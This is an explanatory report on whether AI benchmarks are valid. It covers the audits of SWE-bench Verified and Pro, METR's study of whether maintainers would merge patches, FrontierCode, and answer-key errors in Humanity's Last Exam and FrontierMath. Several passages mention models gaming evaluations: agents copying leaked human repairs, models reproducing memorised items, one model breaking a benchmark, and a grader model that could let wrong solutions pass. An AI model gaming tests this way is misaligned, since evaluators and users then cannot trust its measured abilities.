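- Mathematics and coding are two abilities that correlate at 0.5, and each test correlates at 0.8 with its own ability. Within a subject, this gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and across subjects 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.
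- One general ability affects all four tests, and each subject also has an independent ability of its own. Each test correlates at about 0.57 with the general ability and 0.57 with its subject's. The general ability contributes 0.57² ≈ 0.32 to every pair of tests, and the subject's ability adds another 0.32 within a subject, for a total of 0.64.

Correlated scores on "reasoning" benchmarks are weak evidence of general reasoning, because the same correlations can arise with or without a general ability. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests a stronger test, which is to change a model's training in a way that should improve one ability and see which scores go up. This test is unusually practical with AI, although it is rarely possible to change just one ability.

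The deeper problem, according to Salaudeen and colleagues, is that nobody knows which AI evaluation scores should agree. Psychologists have detailed, if disputed, accounts of how human abilities such as working memory relate to each other and to particular tests, but there is no such account for AI systems. An AI system that reasons well in physics, for example, may not reason well in psychology.

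### Hardt's case for rankings

If most benchmarks have such weak support, it is hard to explain how they guided a field that has advanced so fast. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt accepts all the usual criticisms, including gaming, narrow goals and poor transfer to the real world. Hardt argues that benchmarks worked because they ranked models correctly, even though the scores themselves meant little.

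The best evidence that model rankings carry over between datasets comes from image recognition. CIFAR-10 has only tiny pictures in ten classes, but popular models rank in largely the same order on it as on the much bigger ImageNet. ImageNet's rankings also carry over to many other datasets. Researchers then built ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could in everything but size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy, however, changed even between similar datasets.

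Hardt has shown that benchmarks can be valid for one modest kind of claim, that model A is better than model B. This is a strong defense of benchmarks, because researchers who are trying to improve a method mostly need to know which of two versions is better. A test can answer that reliably without measuring something as broad as "vision", and thousands of such comparisons add up to progress. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm now rests largely on whether it beats the previous best on a relevant benchmark. Salaudeen and colleagues agree with Hardt more than it first appears. They accept the evidence and call it a sort of criterion validity, since a better score on one task predicts a better score on another.

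As Hardt says, it is less clear that this still holds for language models. The ImageNet models all learned from the same training set, but language models learn from different and mostly undisclosed data, so a weaker model can score higher because its training included more preparation for the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) reports that existing benchmarks rank models differently even when they are supposed to test similar skills. It proposes giving every model the same extra training on a benchmark's task before testing it, and finds that the rankings then agree much better.

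That supports Hardt's explanation, but it also changes what the ranking measures. Zhang and colleagues compare how well models perform after identical preparation, which suits a developer who plans to train a model further. A customer who will use a model as released needs to know how well it performs with whatever practice it has already had.

Adding weak models to a leaderboard that combines many tasks can also change which model leads, a weakness shared by voting systems. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model B beats model A on two tasks and loses to it on the third, so B leads with an average rank of 1.33 to A's 1.67. Two weaker models then join. They finish last on the first two tasks but land between A and B on the third, where B drops from second place to fourth. B's average rank becomes 2 while A's stays at 1.67, so A now leads, although neither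 model has changed. Hardt reports that this can happen at the top of popular multi-task benchmarks, and that rankings are more sensitive to added models when the tasks are more varied.

### When a ranking is enough

A ranking is often enough for choosing between models. A company that has already decided to buy a coding assistant needs to know which candidate is best for its kind of code, but not what a score of 70% means. The benchmark's tasks still have to resemble the company's own, and someone has to test all the candidates under the same conditions. If one developer's figure is ten points higher than an outsider would measure, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a table of self-reported scores can put the wrong model first.

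Identifying the best available model does not show that it can do a job, because it may still not be good enough. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that two models had roughly tied for the lead on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, but that none of the six tested could reliably meet the organisation's standards.

The same problem arises when measuring how dangerous models are. A correct ranking of models by how much they could help someone build a weapon would identify the most dangerous one, but all of them might be harmless, or all of them might be too dangerous to release. Officials need to know where a model stands relative to some threshold, and Salaudeen and colleagues note that even a perfect measurement leads to the wrong decision if the threshold is in the wrong place. Hardt's evidence is least reassuring here, since absolute scores failed to carry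 over between datasets.

For such decisions, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend settling how much risk is acceptable before looking at the evidence, and requiring more evidence where mistakes would do more harm. They would want strict conditions and independent replication before anyone relied on a model's reasoning in medical triage, but would require much less evidence for a puzzle game. They also warn that the EU AI Act's classification of models by systemic risk may become meaningless if the benchmarks behind it don't measure risk.

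### Outside audits

People who build a benchmark or score highest on it have reasons not to look closely for its faults. Eriksson and colleagues list misaligned incentives among the field's systemic problems and describe benchmarking as shaped by commercial and competitive pressure. *BetterBench* (2024), an early attempt at an outside check, drew up 46 quality criteria from expert interviews and earlier research. It scored 24 benchmarks on them and found clear differences in quality, including among widely used ones.

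In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI began an ongoing series of audits called Benchmark Reviews. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says the series is meant to provide a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Epoch AI grades each benchmark "Verified" or "Flawed", or decides that there is too little information to judge. In the batch announced on 23 October, it graded one benchmark Verified and three Flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

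Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate what share of the field is sound, especially since Epoch AI chose them. The four without a verdict still matter, because an outsider who can't judge a benchmark's quality has little reason to trust a claim based on it. Makers who keep their items private could still show them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

Epoch AI is not a complete outsider, because it builds its own benchmarks and does some commissioned work, although grants and donations pay for most of its benchmarking. Its tests can also fail. Stewart mentions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark. A second, independent auditor would make the verdicts easier to trust.

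NIST's draft guidance on running benchmarks could make careful testing routine in government procurement. Consistent settings and accurate error bars would prevent discrepancies like the one over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An agency that buys a model based on its score would still need evidence that the score predicts how well the model will do the agency's own work.

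## Coding tests built from real repositories: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Software is a good field for studying whether scores predict real work, because programmers keep a public record of problems in their code and the fixes their projects accepted. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) turned this record into a benchmark. Earlier coding tests mostly involved writing a short, self-contained function, while each SWE-bench item requires a fix somewhere in a codebase averaging 438,000 lines. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the items.

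Two successors to SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified (2024) and SWE-bench Pro (2025), became standard coding benchmarks in model announcements. OpenAI endorsed each, then dropped both in 2026 after its reviewers found many faulty items.

### How a bug report becomes an item

Most open-source projects keep their code on the website GitHub in a *repository*, a set of files with a complete history of changes. A user who finds a bug describes it in an *issue*. A programmer then proposes a change, called a *pull request*, which often contains a fix and new tests. The project's *maintainers*, who are responsible for its code, review the pull request and decide whether to merge it into the project.

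Jimenez and colleagues built their items from this material in four steps:

1. Collect about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects in the programming language Python.
2. Keep those that the maintainers merged, that resolve an issue and that change the project's tests.
3. Separate the tests from the repair, which becomes the reference solution.
4. Run the tests on the code before and after the repair, and drop the item unless at least one test fails before and passes after.

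These steps left 2,294 items. For each one, the model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the files. It isn't given the tests or the human repair. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests check that the bug is gone, and *pass-to-pass* tests check that what worked before still works. The patch succeeds only if it passes all of them.

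One good item comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The issue describes a function that crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs the function on that expression and checks the result, so any working repair will pass.

Many items are less fair because programmers write tests to check their own fix, without allowing for other fixes that would work. In one item from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user complains that a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test requires the function to give a warning in exact words that nobody could work out from the complaint, because the programmers settled on them later, while discussing the pull request.

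OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such items. The company hired 93 developers to review 1,699 items, with three people judging each one separately. They rated from 0 to 3 how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid repairs. OpenAI removed an item if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. This eliminated 68.3% of the items, and OpenAI chose 500 from the remainder. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33.2%. Scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, which suggests that the filter had removed impossible items and not just hard ones.

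### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Between the summer of 2025 and early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the models or the test items were responsible for this slow progress. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on every item and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these items, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 items (59.4%).

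Forty-nine of the faulty items had tests that were too narrow, meaning they required a detail of the human repair that a correct solution doesn't need. In an item from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue is a request for diagrams to show the types that programmers have declared for their variables. The human repair added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A patch that fixes the diagrams but names its function something else makes the tests crash before they check any diagram.

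Another 26 items had tests that were too wide because they checked for work the model wasn't asked to do. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three problems in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The item's description covers only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem described and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven faulty items had various problems.

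Three developers had approved each of these items in 2024. They had to imagine which valid solutions a test might reject, whereas the 2026 reviewers had a list of items that a strong model kept failing.

### How high an honest score could go

If 82 of the 500 items are unfair, a perfect programmer who knows nothing about the hidden tests would solve the other 418 and score 83.6%. The best score had stalled less than three points below that.

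The calculation assumes that such a programmer fails all the faulty items and passes all the others. OpenAI describes the faulty items as extremely difficult or impossible, so a programmer could still pass a few, for instance by happening to choose the name `get_annotation`. Nobody audited the other 362 items. They must be solvable, since o3 solved them consistently, but some of their tests may accept incorrect repairs.

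OpenAI chose the 138 items because o3 had trouble with them, and unfair tests are one cause of such trouble. The items are therefore not a random sample, and the 59.4% fault rate cannot be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit supports a minimum of about 82 faulty items, or 16.4% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a fault rate of 5% to 10%, partly because maintainers had merged every reference repair. However, a merged repair shows only that the problem has a good solution, not that the tests will accept a different one.

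Later models scored well above 83.6%. *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by Morph, which sells access to coding models, lists developer-reported scores of up to 95.0%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A model with that score fails 25 items, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have been very good at guessing unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have remembered the human repairs, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

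### Asking models to recite the solution

OpenAI first suspected contamination in its GPT-5.2, which solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Those 31 items are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

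To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received an item's identifier, description, human-written fix and tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the item. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new and specific information the other model had revealed. Because GPT-5 already had the answer, a second judge checked that it hadn't disclosed too much to the other model, and people reviewed the strongest examples before publication.

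All three models reproduced parts of benchmark items. Gemini reproduced details of a Django issue and the exact change to a pattern that checks usernames when given only the item's identifier. Claude quoted a code comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reconstructed a fix from a fragment of the issue.

A model that reproduces a repair this precisely has almost certainly seen it in training. It could have seen the repair outside the benchmark, in the public history of a widely copied project. Reproducing the repair also does not prove that the model relied on memory when it solved the item, or that it would have failed otherwise. OpenAI says that models are more likely to succeed on problems they have seen, but it does not give the size of the effect. The probe can also miss contamination, because a model may have learned enough to help it solve an item without being able to reproduce the repair.

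Measuring how much memorization raises a score requires comparable items that the model can't have seen, such as problems newer than its training data. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues made a similar comparison between items from before 2023 and later ones. Given the relevant files, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the earlier items and 4.23% of the later ones. They took the small difference as a sign that models were not simply recalling newer versions of the code, but Claude 2 solved so few items that the comparison could hardly have detected a moderate effect.

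### What SWE-bench Pro changed

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) differs from Verified mainly in using code that AI developers were less likely to have trained models on, requiring bigger repairs, and describing the problems in more detail.

SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 items. The 731 public items and 858 that Scale AI keeps private come from open-source projects with "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected these licences to discourage AI companies from training on the code. The other 276 items come from the private code of 18 startups.

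The licences are only a deterrent, since developers can still copy public code. OpenAI's questioning found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but the cases were rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete repair from memory. Answers can also leak during the test. Morph describes a March 2026 bug report that the items' files included the project's later history, where an agent could look up the human repair. The person who filed the report found that agents had copied the repair this way in 21 of 100 trial items.

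The private code offers a better check for contamination. In Scale AI's own tests, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5% on the public items and 51.5% on the startups' code, according to Morph. GPT-5.4 fell further, from 59.1% to 43.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 51.9% to 47.1%. Contamination may explain some of these drops, but the startups' code may also be harder, and each private score has a margin of error of about six points because it is based on 276 items. The 858 open-source items that Scale AI keeps private would make a cleaner comparison because they resemble the public ones, and Scale AI is saving them for that purpose.

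On SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 items need a change of only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues excluded changes that small from SWE-bench Pro, where the average reference repair alters 107 lines across four files. To keep the tests fair, they had people add to each description a list of requirements and the names of any functions the tests expect. This directly addresses the problem with items like the pylint one. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

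Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to tests rejecting valid solutions, although some of it could also come from models misunderstanding the shorter task. Including a specification makes the tasks less realistic, because few bug reports come with one. One SWE-bench Pro task is to add Google Books as a data source for an online library catalogue, and its instructions are about 6,000 characters long. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a newer rival, presents this task as an example of over-specification.

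### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, notes that the best models' scores on the public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that rise may have come from changes in how developers ran the test.

The 23.3% score is for GPT-5 at medium effort, which Deng and colleagues limited to 50 turns and $2 per item. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% within the same limits. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists the same model at 41.8% with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. Looser limits thus added about 16 points with the same model and items.

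LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* traces the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5, in a table that Anthropic published at the model's launch in June 2026. Developers use their own scaffolds for such figures. Morph reports that GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% in OpenAI's scaffold and 41.0% in Scale AI's. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose similarly in February 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that a major upgrade of the scaffold, computing environments and token limits "led to model performance improving significantly".

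On Scale AI's leaderboard, the best score rose from 43.6% in the autumn of 2025 to 61.5% now, a gain of 18 points instead of 57. Even this comparison isn't exact, because the top models ran in a newer scaffold and the leaderboard has no entry for Claude Fable 5 or anything stronger. Models clearly improved, but these figures can't show by how much.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's second audit relied more on AI. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public items and flagged 286 as possibly faulty. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged items in two ways. In one, AI agents ran the tests, explored the code and examined failed attempts, then a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each item and formed their own view before looking at the AI's analysis.

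The agents and researcher judged 200 items (27.4% of the public set) broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

SWE-bench Pro had both kinds of fault found in SWE-bench Verified. Some tests demanded details that the instructions left out, and some instructions omitted whole requirements, even though people had added lists of requirements. The auditors also found misleading instructions that contradicted the tests, and tests with such low coverage that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the public items, and the agents named it in 4.1%. Because low coverage produces undeserved passes, an audit that starts from models' failures, as the first one did, will rarely find it.

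Low-coverage tests don't lower the highest score a model can honestly get, so the calculation has to exclude them. This leaves roughly 170 unfair items by the agents' count and 180 by the engineers'. Under the same assumptions as before, a model could honestly score at most 75% to 77%. Claude Fable 5 failed about 144 of the 731 items, so it must have passed at least 26 that OpenAI considered unfair.

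| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public items) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 500 | 731 |
| Items that people audited | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automated filter flagged them |
| Items judged faulty | 82 | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of all items | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Highest score without luck or memory | About 84% | About 75% to 77% |
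| Highest score a developer has reported | 95.0% | 89.9% |

The two fault rates aren't directly comparable, because the second audit searched more broadly for faults. Neither rate covers the whole benchmark. Human reviewers didn't check the 445 items that the filter passed, so the true share of broken items in SWE-bench Pro could be higher than 30%.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result, since Anthropic's models led on both benchmarks. Outsiders can check the public items, and Scale AI has since revised the set. According to Morph, Scale AI released a validated version with 642 public items in September 2026. If all of those come from the original 731, Scale AI dropped 89, so it must have repaired or kept more than half of the 200 items that OpenAI's agents and researcher had judged broken.

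Ganhotra concludes from this history that there should be "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each leaderboard would have to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of items. The second score would be especially useful here, because a model whose lead disappeared on the cleaner items probably owed that lead to guessing or memory.

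### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Even if every unfair test were removed, some patches that no maintainer would want would still pass. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how common these patches are. "PR" is short for pull request, and "main" is the official version of a project's code.

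METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them.

That result shows how much maintainers' decisions vary, and METR adjusted for it by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted rate is 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24.2 points below the models' test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

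The size of the gap depends on the 68%, which comes from just 47 repairs and has a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%. METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty. There is little doubt that a gap exists, because it appeared in all three projects.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, some for breaking other code, and some for not fixing the bug. GPT-5 did noticeably worse than Anthropic's models on code quality. A ranking by test results alone could therefore mislead a team that has to maintain the code.

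The study is the best available evidence on the criterion validity of SWE-bench Verified, but it doesn't show that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for models of late 2026.

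METR's review and OpenAI's audit measured different things. METR's maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests and found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues involved, or 3.7%. OpenAI's engineers judged whether an item's tests could reject a good solution, and they found faults in 59.4% of the items they audited. An item with unfair tests can count toward OpenAI's figure but not METR's, because the patches METR reviewed for it may have been bad anyway. METR's sample is also small enough to be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%.

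### Tests that grade for acceptance

Several newer benchmarks try to measure directly whether a patch is good enough to merge. The most detailed is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, a maintainer lists the faults that would block a merge. A patch with any of them scores zero, and other patches earn points for qualities such as readability.

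FrontierCode deals with narrow tests by having a language model adjust them before they run, for example to match the function names in a patch. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they ought to fail, because a test that passes while the bug is still there doesn't detect it. The person who writes each task looks for loopholes by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a good solution that differs from the reference to see whether the grader accepts it.

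One task is to add a function that prints warnings and use it for every existing warning message in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long message and printed the remaining lines the old way. The patch would have passed ordinary tests because the program behaves the same, but it fails this task because the message would be split if someone later changed where warnings go. A drawback of this strictness is that each task is graded by the standards of the people who wrote it, and METR's maintainers often rejected fixes that their own projects had merged.

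The best model scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks in June 2026. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version with larger tasks and more blocking criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on it with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the repair the project merged, often because reviewers had found subtle errors in the merged version. SWE-bench, by contrast, treats the merged repair as correct by definition.

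Cognition's evidence that its grading works is harder to assess. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but elsewhere in the same announcement they apply the 81% to all grading errors. The tasks are private, and Epoch AI's verdict on the previous version, in *FrontierCode 1.1*, is "Not enough info". Cognition could settle much of this by repeating METR's experiment, showing finished patches to maintainers who hadn't written the criteria and counting how often they agree with the grader.

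Snorkel AI takes a similar approach with shorter, more natural instructions. An agent follows recipes from experts to write tests suited to each submitted solution, and the score also reflects how well the code follows the project's conventions. As with FrontierCode's adjusted tests, a model helps decide what counts as correct, and it could adjust a test so that a wrong solution passes.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on private code licensed from companies, in tasks such as billing and tax calculations. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. The benchmark has only ten tasks, and each agent attempts every task eight times. The standard error of the 38.8% score could be from 5 to 15 percentage points, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

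## Very hard expert questions: Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

Questions with short factual answers need only an answer key, so they avoid the faulty software tests that undermined SWE-bench. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and FrontierMath both took this approach after models began to score above 90% on older exams such as MMLU. HLE covers more than a hundred academic subjects, and FrontierMath covers modern mathematics. For both, specialists wrote original questions that the best models of the time could rarely answer. Audits later found faults in a large share of each benchmark's questions.

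### How the two tests work

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI organised HLE and described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About three quarters of the questions call for a short exact answer like this, and the rest are multiple choice. Each question had to get through four steps:

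1. The author submits the question with its answer and a detailed solution.
2. Several leading models try it. It goes forward only if they fail or, for multiple choice, if they do worse on average than random guessing.
3. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees suggest improvements.
4. The organisers and expert reviewers choose the final set.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question the models could not answer correctly, and about 13,000 succeeded. Reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates and then to 2,500 public questions and a private set. The organisers keep the private set to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public questions. Contributors won $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

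Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. Its first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model taking the test can run Python code and use up to a million tokens (fragments of words), then submits a short program that returns its answer. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one.

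OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses. Only 12 of the current 338 problems are public. OpenAI's funding and access caused a controversy in December 2024, when the company announced that its o3 model had scored 25%. Earlier models had solved only 2%, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*. Several contributors had not known that OpenAI was paying or could see their problems. The consultancy Digital Applied reports in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI has since withheld 20 of the Tier 4 problems from OpenAI so that it can compare scores on problems the company has and hasn't seen.

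Scores on both tests have risen quickly. On HLE, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and GPT-5 later scored 25.3%. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 40.4% on the questions without images. The first HLE scores were low partly because the organisers had removed questions that the models of the time could answer. On FrontierMath, every model scored under 2% at launch, and Claude Fable 5 reached about 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4 in June 2026. About 40 strong undergraduates and experts who tried 23 of the easier problems in 2025 averaged 19%. Epoch AI had not yet corrected the answer key, so some of their correct answers may also have been marked wrong.

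### Why discarding solved questions concentrates errors

Suppose specialists submit 1,000 draft questions, and 50 of them, or 5%, have wrong answer keys. Models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, and the organisers discard those 760. If the models never match a wrong key, all 50 faulty questions remain, along with 190 sound ones. Faulty questions then make up 50 of the remaining 240, or 21%.

In general, if a fraction *e* of drafts have wrong keys and models solve a fraction *p* of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is

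e / ( e + (1 − e)(1 − p) )

The stronger the models, the worse the problem gets:

| Wrong keys among drafts | Models solve 50% of sound drafts | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 9% | 17% | 29% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 34% | 51% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% | 69% |

Models sometimes match a wrong answer key, by luck or by making the same mistake as the question's author. If they matched one wrong key in five, the 21% in the example would fall to 17%.

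HLE's figures suggest a filter of about this strength. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and no model matched any of them, 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed would be faulty, or 27%. This estimate is rough because contributors could revise a question and try again, so there were fewer questions than attempts, and the human reviewers should have caught some errors afterwards. But the prizes rewarded people for questions that models got wrong, and a wrong key can make a correct model answer count as wrong.

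*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, measured how heavily answer-key problems are concentrated in the questions that models miss. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 612 questions that twelve models had already tried, without seeing the models' answers. A second reviewer tried to defend every key that the auditor had criticised. Both rejected the keys of 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed (61%), 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed (13%), and none of the 60 they checked from those that every model had solved. Of the 65 rejected keys for questions that every model had missed, only 18 were plainly wrong. Most of the others belonged to questions that were ambiguous or had a second, equally good answer.

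Errors can accumulate this way even without a filter. As models improve on any fixed test, they solve the sound questions, and the faulty ones become a larger share of what they still miss. A benchmark can therefore look hardest when few sound questions are left to solve.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found some of HLE's chemistry and biology answers puzzling, so its experts used the company's software to check them against published evidence. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that this evidence directly contradicted HLE's answers to 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only questions in these subjects. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models fail. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that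 reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. HLE's makers did their own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted only 668 as published, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

One faulty question concerns a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. Test-takers had to give the acceptance rate when the two models are identical. The answer key gave a rate below 100%, because rounding on graphics chips can differ slightly between drafting and checking. But the question was about the theoretical rate, which is exactly 100%.

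Almost three quarters of HLE's items were repaired or marked uncertain, but not all of them are faulty. Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the author's worked solution, which is not scored, and many of the uncertain items are in fields such as the humanities, where the auditors could not settle the answer. The scores allow a better estimate of the faulty share. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the items whose question or answer had changed, but 10.0 points on the whole text-only test, so those items must make up about 26% of it. Most of the other models' results give nearly the same figure.

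| Model | All text-only items, as published | After repair | Repaired items only, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

After the repairs, the weaker models did much better on the repaired items than on the test as a whole. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, solved 47.5% of the repaired items, against 36.4% overall. This would be expected if many of these questions had passed the filter because their answer keys were wrong rather than because they were hard. The gap may also have arisen because models helped with the checks and suggested some of the repairs, which could have biased the new answers towards those that models tend to give.

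Wrong answer keys had also made models look more overconfident than they were. Models taking the test state how confident they are in each answer, and "Humanity's Last Exam" reported that most were very confident in wrong answers. On the repaired items, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28, because some of the confident answers that had been marked wrong were correct.

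Physicists found an even larger effect in their own subject. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) had specialists in each subfield review the questions, reference solutions and model answers from six physics benchmarks. They traced most of the audited answers that had been marked incorrect to a bad answer key, a grading error or an unclear question. On HLE's physics questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after experts corrected or excluded the flawed ones. Part of that rise comes from the exclusions, because the second score covers only the questions they kept.

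### The correction of FrontierMath

Epoch AI had reason to think FrontierMath had a lower error rate. Mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20, a rate Epoch AI compared to ImageNet's. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and allowed for errors in 10% as a precaution.

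In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct. After people reviewed the whole set, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June. It had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the set. The rate was similar in the easier tiers (128 of 300) and in Tier 4 (19 of 50).

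The 1-in-20 estimate was probably so far off because the second reviewers missed most of the errors. Checking an answer key properly can mean solving the problem again, which takes hours or days, and a reviewer reading through a plausible solution can easily overlook a small slip. The choice of problems doesn't explain the gap, because the sample was random.

The low estimate also distorted conclusions about the models. Epoch AI reasoned in 2025 that models had collectively solved 57% of the problems and that about 20% were probably out of their reach. But only 58% of the problems later turned out to be error-free. Either the models had already solved nearly all of the error-free problems, or some of the problems that Epoch AI later corrected had been counted as solved. Either way, there is much less evidence that a fifth of the test was beyond the models.

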